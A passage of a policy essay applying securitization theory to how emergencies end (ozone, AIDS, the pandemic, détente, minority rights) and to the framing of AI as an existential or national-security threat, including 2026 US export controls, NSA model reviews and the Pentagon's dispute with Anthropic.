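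**The losers from change are paid or persuaded.** This helps, though some emergencies ended without it. The ozone treaty did it most thoroughly, through a fund for developing countries and exemptions for asthma inhalers. But more than 20 million Americans lost Medicaid coverage without compensation as the pandemic rules ended. Willy Brandt never persuaded many of his opponents, and Ostpolitik went ahead because they lost in parliament and in court. Payment matters most when the losers can block the change, as China and India could have done by staying out of the ozone treaty.

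**Rivals recognize each other's interests.** This condition was central to détente but is irrelevant to a virus. Western recognition of the post-war borders weakened Eastern governments' best excuse for treating visitors as subversives. It did not remove the measures around nuclear weapons, and both superpowers kept missiles on alert after 1972. Mutual recognition was never an option in the war on terror. Hansen observed in 2012 that Western governments were scaling the war back without accepting al-Qaeda as legitimate, arguing instead that local forces in Iraq and Afghanistan could take over. The emergency of 2001 stayed in force even after American troops left Afghanistan.

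**A standing body takes over the routine work.** This can help or do harm. The commission that handled disputes under the SALT agreements kept some complaints from becoming public accusations, and health ministries now run HIV clinics. But the routine work of the civilian agency that Congress created in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme included keeping secrets. So it matters what the body does and who can overrule it. Hansen raises the possibility that treating a disease as a technical matter protects its budget from political fights. But a new president interrupted the work of PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, within days of taking office, even though it had its own clinics and supply chains.

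**Powers lapse unless someone renews them.** This helps when the person who must agree to the renewal is not the person who uses the power. Otherwise renewal becomes a formality, as with the proclamation of September 2001. Measures without an expiry date can also end, as when Congress repealed the HIV provision and the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq. Expiry dates can add to a danger when governments attach them to restraints. The SALT I freeze, the inspection rights under the INF Treaty and New START all ran out on schedule.

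**The measures burden the public.** This helps end an emergency where the public can punish officials. Closed schools turned voters against pandemic rules within months, but East Germans lived behind a closed border for 28 years because they could not vote to open it. The HIV entry ban applied to foreigners and still ended, though slowly, because activists and some legislators took up their cause. Enhager, in *Spaces of desecuritisation*, argues that ordinary people can loosen a security measure through their everyday actions. His example is the tens of thousands of Palestinians who regularly crossed the barrier around the West Bank without permits. Their crossings weakened the barrier in practice but did not bring it down.

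Emergency measures seem to have ended most readily when outsiders could both judge whether the measures were still doing any good and refuse to continue them. Most pandemic rules met both conditions, as did the Canadian arrest power. The US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons meets neither.

Governments sometimes give up powers that nobody could have taken from them. Cuba relaxed its sanatorium rule during an economic collapse, when confinement was hard to afford. Bush took the bombers off alert a month after a failed coup in Moscow had left the Soviet Union close to breaking up. In both cases the government had less reason to keep the measure.

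### Roe and Jutila on minority rights

The seven conditions assume that people could, in principle, stop treating an issue as a matter of survival. Roe (2004), in *Securitization and minority rights*, doubts that this is always true. He compares minorities with individual migrants. Neighbours may stop fearing a migrant if they come to see her as a nurse or a tenant. But a national minority asks for its own schools and street signs because it wants to remain a distinct group. Concern for the group's survival helps hold it together, so Roe argues that removing that concern would end the minority as a group. He concludes that desecuritizing minority rights may be "logically impossible" in certain cases, and that governments might do better to manage such disputes than to try to transform them.

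Matti Jutila argued in 2006 that moving minority rights out of emergency politics is "always logically possible", though sometimes impossible in practice. Jutila attributed the difficulty to stories of national identity that leave no room for anyone to be, say, both Hungarian and Slovak. People can revise these stories without giving up their language or their schools.

*European Organizations and Minority Rights in Europe* (Galbreath and McEvoy, 2012) examines whether outside organisations could bring about such a change. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which grew out of the Helsinki talks, created a High Commissioner on National Minorities in 1992 to spot conflicts early. The Council of Europe drafted a treaty on minority rights, and the European Union offered membership to countries that improved their laws. Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia changed their laws, but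 when Estonia and Latvia ratified the treaty, they left their large Russian-speaking populations off their lists of national minorities.

Galbreath and McEvoy conclude that these organisations protected minorities mainly to keep the region stable, and so helped to preserve the idea of minorities as a source of conflict. Kemp, in *Politics and National Minorities*, defends the High Commissioner, citing twenty years of preventing conflict and moving disputes out of security politics. Estonia and Latvia have stayed largely peaceful, which is consistent with Kemp's view but is poor evidence that the High Commissioner prevented conflict there. A country can also be peaceful while many of its residents still lack full political rights.

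This debate has little bearing on ozone, because nobody's identity depended on CFCs. It is more relevant to nuclear weapons, since national identity is one of Walker's six marks of an embedded arsenal. Arms control is close to what Roe recommends, because it manages a fear without trying to remove it. Jutila's approach would require citizens to believe that their country could give up nuclear weapons and keep its identity. That was easier in South Africa, where most citizens did not know the country had nuclear weapons.

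### Does a new threat always replace the old one?

In *No way out* (2006), Andreas Behnke argues that security is part of what constitutes politics, so politics cannot exist without it. In his view, issues leave emergency politics only when another threat displaces them. If he is right, the seven conditions affect only which threat leaves next.

Some of the evidence fits the theory. Hungary's government replaced the pandemic with the war in Ukraine as its reason for ruling by decree, and terrorism overtook AIDS on the international agenda after 2001. But governments always have a new threat to worry about, so a supporter of the theory can always name a replacement. Hansen treats the strong version of the claim as a basic belief about politics that evidence cannot meaningfully test.

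A narrower version of this claim, that the same officials keep the same powers by citing a new threat, can be tested, and it holds in some cases but not all. Hungary's government kept its pandemic powers in 2022 by citing the war in Ukraine. The British and French governments could have cited the war too, but they let their pandemic powers lapse that year.

A new fear can also be less harmful than the old one. Wæver suggested that Europeans had come to see their own violent past as a threat. Unlike fear of a neighbour, which is a reason to arm, fear of another European war gives governments a reason to restrain themselves.

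### Raising and lowering the alarm at the same time

Bourbeau and Vuori argue that people often try to block a security claim before any audience has accepted it, whereas much of the research assumes that an issue first becomes an emergency and only later stops being one. Chinese officials used the slogan "peaceful rise" to answer American talk of a Chinese threat, hoping to keep it from becoming official policy. When neighbours objected to Chinese dams on shared rivers, China offered reassurance and more information. Such efforts can fail. In 2017 the American national security strategy still described China as a "revisionist" power.

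The people who raise an alarm can also limit it. In 2018 the leaders of the Pacific island states called climate change the single greatest threat to their peoples. *Strategic desecuritization under asymmetry* explains that such language can attract money and recognition, but can also draw in larger powers with security interests of their own. The paper argues that weaker states can respond by keeping the sense of urgency while narrowing what they describe as a security matter. It traces this approach in Pacific diplomacy up to 2025, when the leaders declared their region an "Ocean of Peace".

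The UN Security Council similarly combined alarm and restraint in Resolution 1308. The HIV testing it encouraged was voluntary, so the Council had no compulsory programme to dismantle when members lost interest. How people first describe a danger can affect how hard the emergency is to end.

### Too few cases, and famous ones

The table's six rows are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, which have 128 possible combinations if each is either present or absent. The conditions also tend to occur together. During the pandemic, governments had vaccines, weekly figures, expiry dates and an impatient public all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The cases also affected one another. For example, COVID-19 stopped the New START inspections.

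These cases are well known because they were dramatic or long, and ordinary emergencies may end differently. A fairer sample would include more emergencies from outside Europe and North America, routine ones such as the 32 American national emergencies that presidents ended by order, and slow changes such as the one in American cannabis policy. *Unpacking Desecuritization* analyses the cannabis case using Hansen's four forms.

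Researchers may reasonably disagree about how to fill in the table. Someone could date the end of the AIDS emergency to 1996, when treatment arrived; to 2005, after which the Security Council held no meeting on it until 2011; or to 2010, when the US entry ban ended. Existing studies are of limited help. *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory* (Baele and Jalea, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from 15 leading journals. Only 82 had empirical content, 48 of those used a clearly identifiable method, and 13 fully explained and justified it. The review left out books and specialist regional journals, which may well be more careful with evidence.

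### If ozone was never an emergency

Sears counted ozone as a success, but Floyd treats a measure as non-exceptional if non-emergency law already allows it, so by her definition American controls under the 1977 statute were not exceptional.

If ozone depletion counts as an emergency that ended, it supports three of the conditions. Companies developed substitutes, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and a standing body ran the treaty. It is also evidence against the idea that expiry dates matter, because the controls on CFCs have none.

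If we leave out the ozone case, paying the losers looks much less promising. The main remaining example is West Germany's payments to East Germany for the release of prisoners, which is a poor model to copy. The evidence for remedies then comes almost entirely from two diseases, and medicine may not be a good guide to other dangers. Expiry dates look slightly better. The case for readable figures and for outsiders who can refuse a renewal hardly changes, because most of the evidence comes from the pandemic and from surveillance law.

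The ozone case would then be evidence about how governments can avoid emergency politics. An ordinary law and an adjustable treaty left them with little need for emergency powers.

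## How AI came to be described as a threat to survival

Ozone campaigners warned of a danger to the whole planet, and governments responded with ordinary law. Warnings about AI are harder to interpret because people often merge two different claims. One is that AI itself could wipe out humanity or permanently take away people's control over their future. The other is that a rival country, usually China, could get so far ahead in AI that the speaker's own country would be powerless against it.

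These claims support opposite policies. Rival governments share an interest in slowing the technology down if it is the danger, but if the danger is the rival, each has a reason to speed up and keep its work secret, as happened with the bomb after 1946. Some people hold both views and argue that the United States needs a lead over China so that it can be careful without falling behind. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, accepts that reasoning but concludes that American companies should stop pushing ahead until they can keep out state hackers, because a theft would eliminate the lead.

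### Humanity as the thing to protect

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control eventually. For decades the idea mainly interested novelists, philosophers and a few computer scientists. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wider public in 2014. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause.

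On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind current AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies' leaders endorsed a warning about their own product, unlike DuPont, which had spent years disputing the case against its product. Critics suspected the leaders of advertising how powerful their product was, or of inviting rules that smaller competitors could not afford.

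The statement named a threat and something to protect but proposed no particular measure, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about remedies to sign. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't show whether powers adopted to deal with AI would last, because most pandemic powers lapsed and most nuclear ones did not.

Governments first responded collectively at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The week before, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had quoted the extinction statement in a speech, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. They accepted a weaker version of the claim and committed to research and further meetings, but not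 to any exceptional measures.

### A lead in AI as a matter of national survival

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run huge numbers of these artificial researchers and might soon build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In his view, whoever built it first would have a decisive military advantage, perhaps even against nuclear weapons.

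Aschenbrenner thought AI laboratories were so badly protected that China could steal their work. He expected the American government to take charge in something like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He also worried about losing control of superintelligence, but hoped a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make it safe.

By 2026 others were making narrower versions of the security argument. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed an "AI threat fusion center" after Anthropic held back its Mythos 5 model because of what it could do in cyberattacks. American officials have used the term "fusion center" since the September 2001 attacks for offices where agencies pool intelligence. In November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that securing the leading laboratories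 is a national security responsibility and should not be left to the companies as a business decision.

Protecting a laboratory from thieves is a more modest aim than winning a race to superintelligence, but the word "security" can spread to other decisions. As Congress debated who should govern advanced AI, Kristoffersen (2026) cautioned in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. Wæver had the same worry about "security" in general.

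Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and both dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. In February Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said that it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems. Neither change of name created any emergency powers.

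### Threat language and risk language in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined how American institutions and experts talk about AI. They collected 25 "speech acts" from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", counted how often each code appeared, and noted which appeared together.

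"Security" was the most frequent code (1,367 uses), followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457). "Threat" was used 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. "Regulation" appeared alongside "risk" 66 times, but alongside "threat" only 7 times and "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared alongside "adversary" 18 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use these patterns to separate threat language, which names an enemy, from risk language, which calls for precaution. The distinction comes partly from Corry's work on riskification. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3% of the codes and "militarization" 1.6%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%, and the report mentioned China 696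 times.

The difference may come from the institutions, since defence bodies look for adversaries and civilian departments write rules. It may also come from the party in power, because most of the documents that emphasise threats date from Donald Trump's first term. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had too few documents to tell.

They also asked whom each text's writers wanted to protect. The table classifies some of the main texts. The scientists' statements are from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024.

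| | Protecting the nation | Protecting humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Threat language | National Security Commission report, "Situational Awareness" | Center for AI Safety statement |
| Risk language | Biden's executive order | International Dialogues statements |

Two of the 25 texts used neither kind of language. One was a 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who discussed AI as an ordinary policy matter.

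Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat language because it mentions extinction and nuclear war. That classification is debatable, since the statement uses the word "risk" twice, names no enemy and proposes nothing that the usual rules forbid.

They don't think concern for the nation always works against humanity. A government that makes developers block help with biological weapons, purely to protect its own citizens, also makes other countries safer. If it forces companies to guard their models against Chinese spies, the models also become harder for terrorists to steal. But a government that mainly wants to beat a rival may cut corners on safety, and in the extreme case the rival might attack its data centres before it could finish. On this view, the measures matter more than whom the speaker meant to protect.

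Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend treating AI as a risk to manage and, over time, moving it into normal politics. They point out that much of what people propose doesn't require an emergency. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, and drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already meet similar requirements. A system in which governments registered, monitored and controlled every AI above a certain capability would probably need people to accept a security claim first. They also concede that managing risk can make insecurity feel permanent.

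The study has several weaknesses. Long documents contribute more passages than short ones, so they dominate the totals. The texts come from one country and predate Trump's second term. The article reports no check on whether two people would code the same passage alike. The sceptical press article it quotes comes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which is not one of the two outlets it names. More importantly, word counts show how officials talk, but not whether anyone accepted what they said or what the officials did next. The recommendation therefore depends much more on securitization theory than on the counts.

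*Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people discuss military AI and nuclear weapons, finds that people portray both technologies either as apocalyptic weapons or as indispensable to national survival. It also finds that regulation increasingly favours risk management and non-proliferation over disarmament or preventive bans. This is a reason to be wary of the recommendation, because risk language can exclude the option of not building something from discussion, even if it is calmer than threat language.

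Threat and risk language also overlap more than the table suggests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) appeals to "decades of national security expertise" and compares AI to nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, but it also proposes published hazard levels and independent examiners, which are standard regulatory tools.

### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

Gideon Futerman, whom Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thank for his comments, criticized "Situational Awareness" in a July 2024 essay posted under the name Deogin. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in "Situational Awareness" and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", he found that 3 referred to an "existential race" with China and only 1 clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity.

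Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to predict. Under Aschenbrenner's assumptions, superintelligence would cost so much to build that a government would pay for it only if it believed national survival was at stake. If officials did not believe this, development would be slower and a pause would have fewer drawbacks. Officials who did believe it might race even against a rival who was far behind. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the German programme had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

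Futerman also doubts that the United States could use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. The government would have to convince people that survival depended on speed, and later convince them that it was safe to slow down. The older emergencies support his doubt, because governments have found it much easier to alarm people than to reassure them.

Futerman's last main objection is that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival that expected this would have a strong motive to attack first. Futerman thinks this gives both sides a reason to agree not to build superintelligence. That is possible, but the Soviet Union and the United States had strong reasons to agree in 1946 and did not. Checking for secret AI work might also be as hard as checking for secret bomb work.

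The strongest reply to Futerman is that governments may treat AI as a security matter whatever commentators say. The Chinese government made AI a national priority in 2017. The National Security Commission was warning about China years before Aschenbrenner wrote, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Jinghan Zeng's 2021 article *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* argues that Beijing used security language to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng traces the appeal of this language to old anxieties about falling behind in technology and about the regime's survival, which great-power rivalry intensifies. He also thinks the language could undermine China's goals for AI.

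Futerman partly accepts this point, saying that the national claim was easier to promote because governments already saw AI as a route to supremacy. But he argues that expert communities can still influence which claim prevails, as scientists did over ozone. The ozone scientists had an easier task, however, because no government wanted CFCs as a weapon. The atomic scientists of 1946, whose claim did not prevail, are a closer comparison.

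In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of human-level AI. It may have taken the idea from Aschenbrenner, but a body created to watch China could easily have reached it alone. Governments would probably have treated AI as a security matter without him. Arguments like his and Futerman's could still affect how much governments spend on a race and how secretly they run it, which are less settled.

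### Worry and consent in the polls of 2026

The American public is one audience for the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and many Americans now accept that this is at least possible. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".

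*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) presents this result alongside five random-sample surveys of general attitudes to AI, and more people were negative than positive in every one. Roser reads the 73% as people who believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair, but someone can be "somewhat concerned" about what "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked what worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

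People who worry about AI also do not necessarily consent to exceptional measures. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and in a Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent testing before release. Both measures are ordinary regulation, and supporting them does not commit anybody to secrecy, surveillance or a government takeover of the laboratories.

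Support for stopping development, a more drastic step, depends heavily on the question. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% favoured a pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found similar support for an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options in 2026, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The dates and wording differ, but many people who accept a pause in a yes-or-no question seem to prefer a milder measure when offered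 one.

Americans are less persuaded by the argument about rivals. In late June 2024, just after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, asked voters how the United States should use its lead in AI. TIME reported that 50% wanted to use it to enforce safety restrictions on every country, and 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

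A more neutral pollster found a similar order of priorities in September 2026. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But President Trump had resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Like Blair over Iraq, an American president who sees AI mainly as a contest with China can act on that view while most voters have other priorities.

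Party differences could make agreement harder. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans hold that view. The gap was slightly wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

The extinction claim is made on behalf of humanity, so American polls cannot show whether humanity accepts it. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. People can like a technology and still fear its worst outcomes, so this result does not show that they reject the extinction claim. The claim about China also depends on acceptance abroad. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) notes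 that American warnings about Chinese AI hardware may not persuade people in Europe, where firms have commercial ties to China and good experience with its products.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the extinction claim because they think it distracts from harm AI already causes. During the Bletchley summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential for him". On this view, a legislator who spends the year on superintelligence will not address biased software or faked images.

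Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 participants to read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

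This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence about politics. A few headlines cannot reproduce years of coverage, and while people can add a worry without giving one up, a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a regulator has a fixed number of staff, so the time they spend on one danger leaves less for another.

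## The exceptional measures governments have taken on AI

In June 2026 the US government decided for the first time who in the world could use two commercial AI models. It cited hacking and foreign spies as its reasons, not human extinction. The table lists this and the other exceptional AI measures that governments had in force or had formally attempted by early December 2026.

| Measure | Danger named | Legal basis and who decides | Does it expire? | Who can contest it? |
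|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Hacking, and use by foreign military intelligence | Export law of 2018; commerce secretary | No end date, but the secretary withdrew it within three weeks | Courts, within narrow limits |
| US review of new models before release, since June 2026 | Cyberattack | Executive order; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers | No | Companies can decline on paper, but the order gives nobody enforceable rights |
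| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, since February 2026 | The company's influence over its own models | Laws on government suppliers; Pentagon | No announced end | Courts, which have disagreed |
| US licences for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely, November 2026 | China's access to computing power | Export rules; Commerce Department | No | Companies, by commenting on the rule, and Congress |
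| US request to pause cryptography research, 2026 | Broken encryption, and theft of the methods by China | None made public; NSA | No announced end | The companies that received it |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Misuse of Chinese technology | Export rules; commerce ministry | Interim registration lasts until a final list takes effect | Chiefly companies, by lobbying the ministry |

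### An export order that switched off two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. On 12 June, shortly after the company released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

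According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards, then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

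The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling one company that it needs a licence, usually to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to a particular Chinese buyer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to every foreigner in the world. Lutnick also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although his department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

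Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not require approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. The letters are also hard to challenge in court, because the 2018 export law exempts these decisions from the main statute people use to sue federal agencies. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued anyway, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

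The order ended through private bargaining. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. A few days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. This exit was much faster than any in the older cases. But the withdrawal left open whether the law allows such an order, so a later secretary can try again.

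### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

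CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* judged the order timid. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economist, had earlier suggested a system like the one for approving new medicines, and the final text was much weaker. The review soon looked less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" for users. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release. Later that month Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they ignored the process in the order.

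The White House completed the framework for these reviews in early August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials presented the document at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, so the companies had to work largely from memory. The framework reportedly requires secure storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them, but it has no process for companies to tell the public about harm a model causes before its release.

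In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". In October, outsiders still did not know which models the system covered or whether companies could share those models with allied governments. Conner works for a think tank close to the Democrats, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime".

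Conner's longer piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, treats the June letter as an implicit threat to companies that do not comply. The letter probably became a threat, but there is little sign that Lutnick was punishing a refusal, since the framework did not exist in June and a Democratic congressman later praised Anthropic's cooperation. The evidence that the system amounts to licensing is stronger. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", though he does not name them. If he is right, companies have only a formal choice about whether to comply.

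Licensing alone is not exceptional. Drug makers need permission to sell a medicine, but they can read the standards, receive written reasons and appeal. AI developers have no comparable protections under the order. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Conner imagines an administration giving one party's campaign early access to a powerful model. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under the present rules.

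*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". VandeHei thinks Clayton's oversight of the NSA almost certainly influenced the choice.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had been in a separate dispute with the government since the winter. It wanted assurances that officials would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the supply-chain risk laws mainly to keep government systems free of equipment that an adversary might have sabotaged, but the Pentagon applied the label to an American company after a disagreement over contract terms.

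In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested the rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

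Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations, but the judges also differed in approach. The California court asked why the government had acted, while the appeals majority deferred to the government's view of the danger. The majority's approach could apply to every AI developer, not just Anthropic, since they can all change their own models.

Just Security notes speculation that this feud also explains the June export order. The government held back OpenAI's model too, which is some evidence against that explanation. The designation is the easiest of these American measures to contest. Anthropic has argued against it in open court, won once, and persuaded one of the three appeals judges.

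### Chips in other countries' data centres

American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China left Chinese companies free to rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

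An interim final rule is "interim" because it takes effect before officials consider comments, not because it is temporary. By attaching the licence to the chips, the department may also avoid the question, raised in Lutnick's June letter, of whether remote use is an export.

The rule could have large effects. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. But the rule is less secretive than the model reviews. Anyone can read it, it applies to all companies, and Congress was debating stricter chip controls in public in early December.

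Export controls have been part of emergency politics before. The main statute behind them lapsed in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the controls in force by declaring and renewing national emergencies. Congress replaced this arrangement with a permanent law in 2018. Officials no longer need a declared emergency to use these powers, so there is no declaration to end.

### A request to stop breaking codes

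Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. In 2026 AI companies told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on some of that mathematics, and the administration asked them to pause. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

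VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had paused, but *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who said that all three had. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic paused in October. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

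Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December in a joint public statement. They said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop customers from using their models to develop attacks. They did not announce a pause. The White House circulated the statement, and Clayton added that cooperation was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security".

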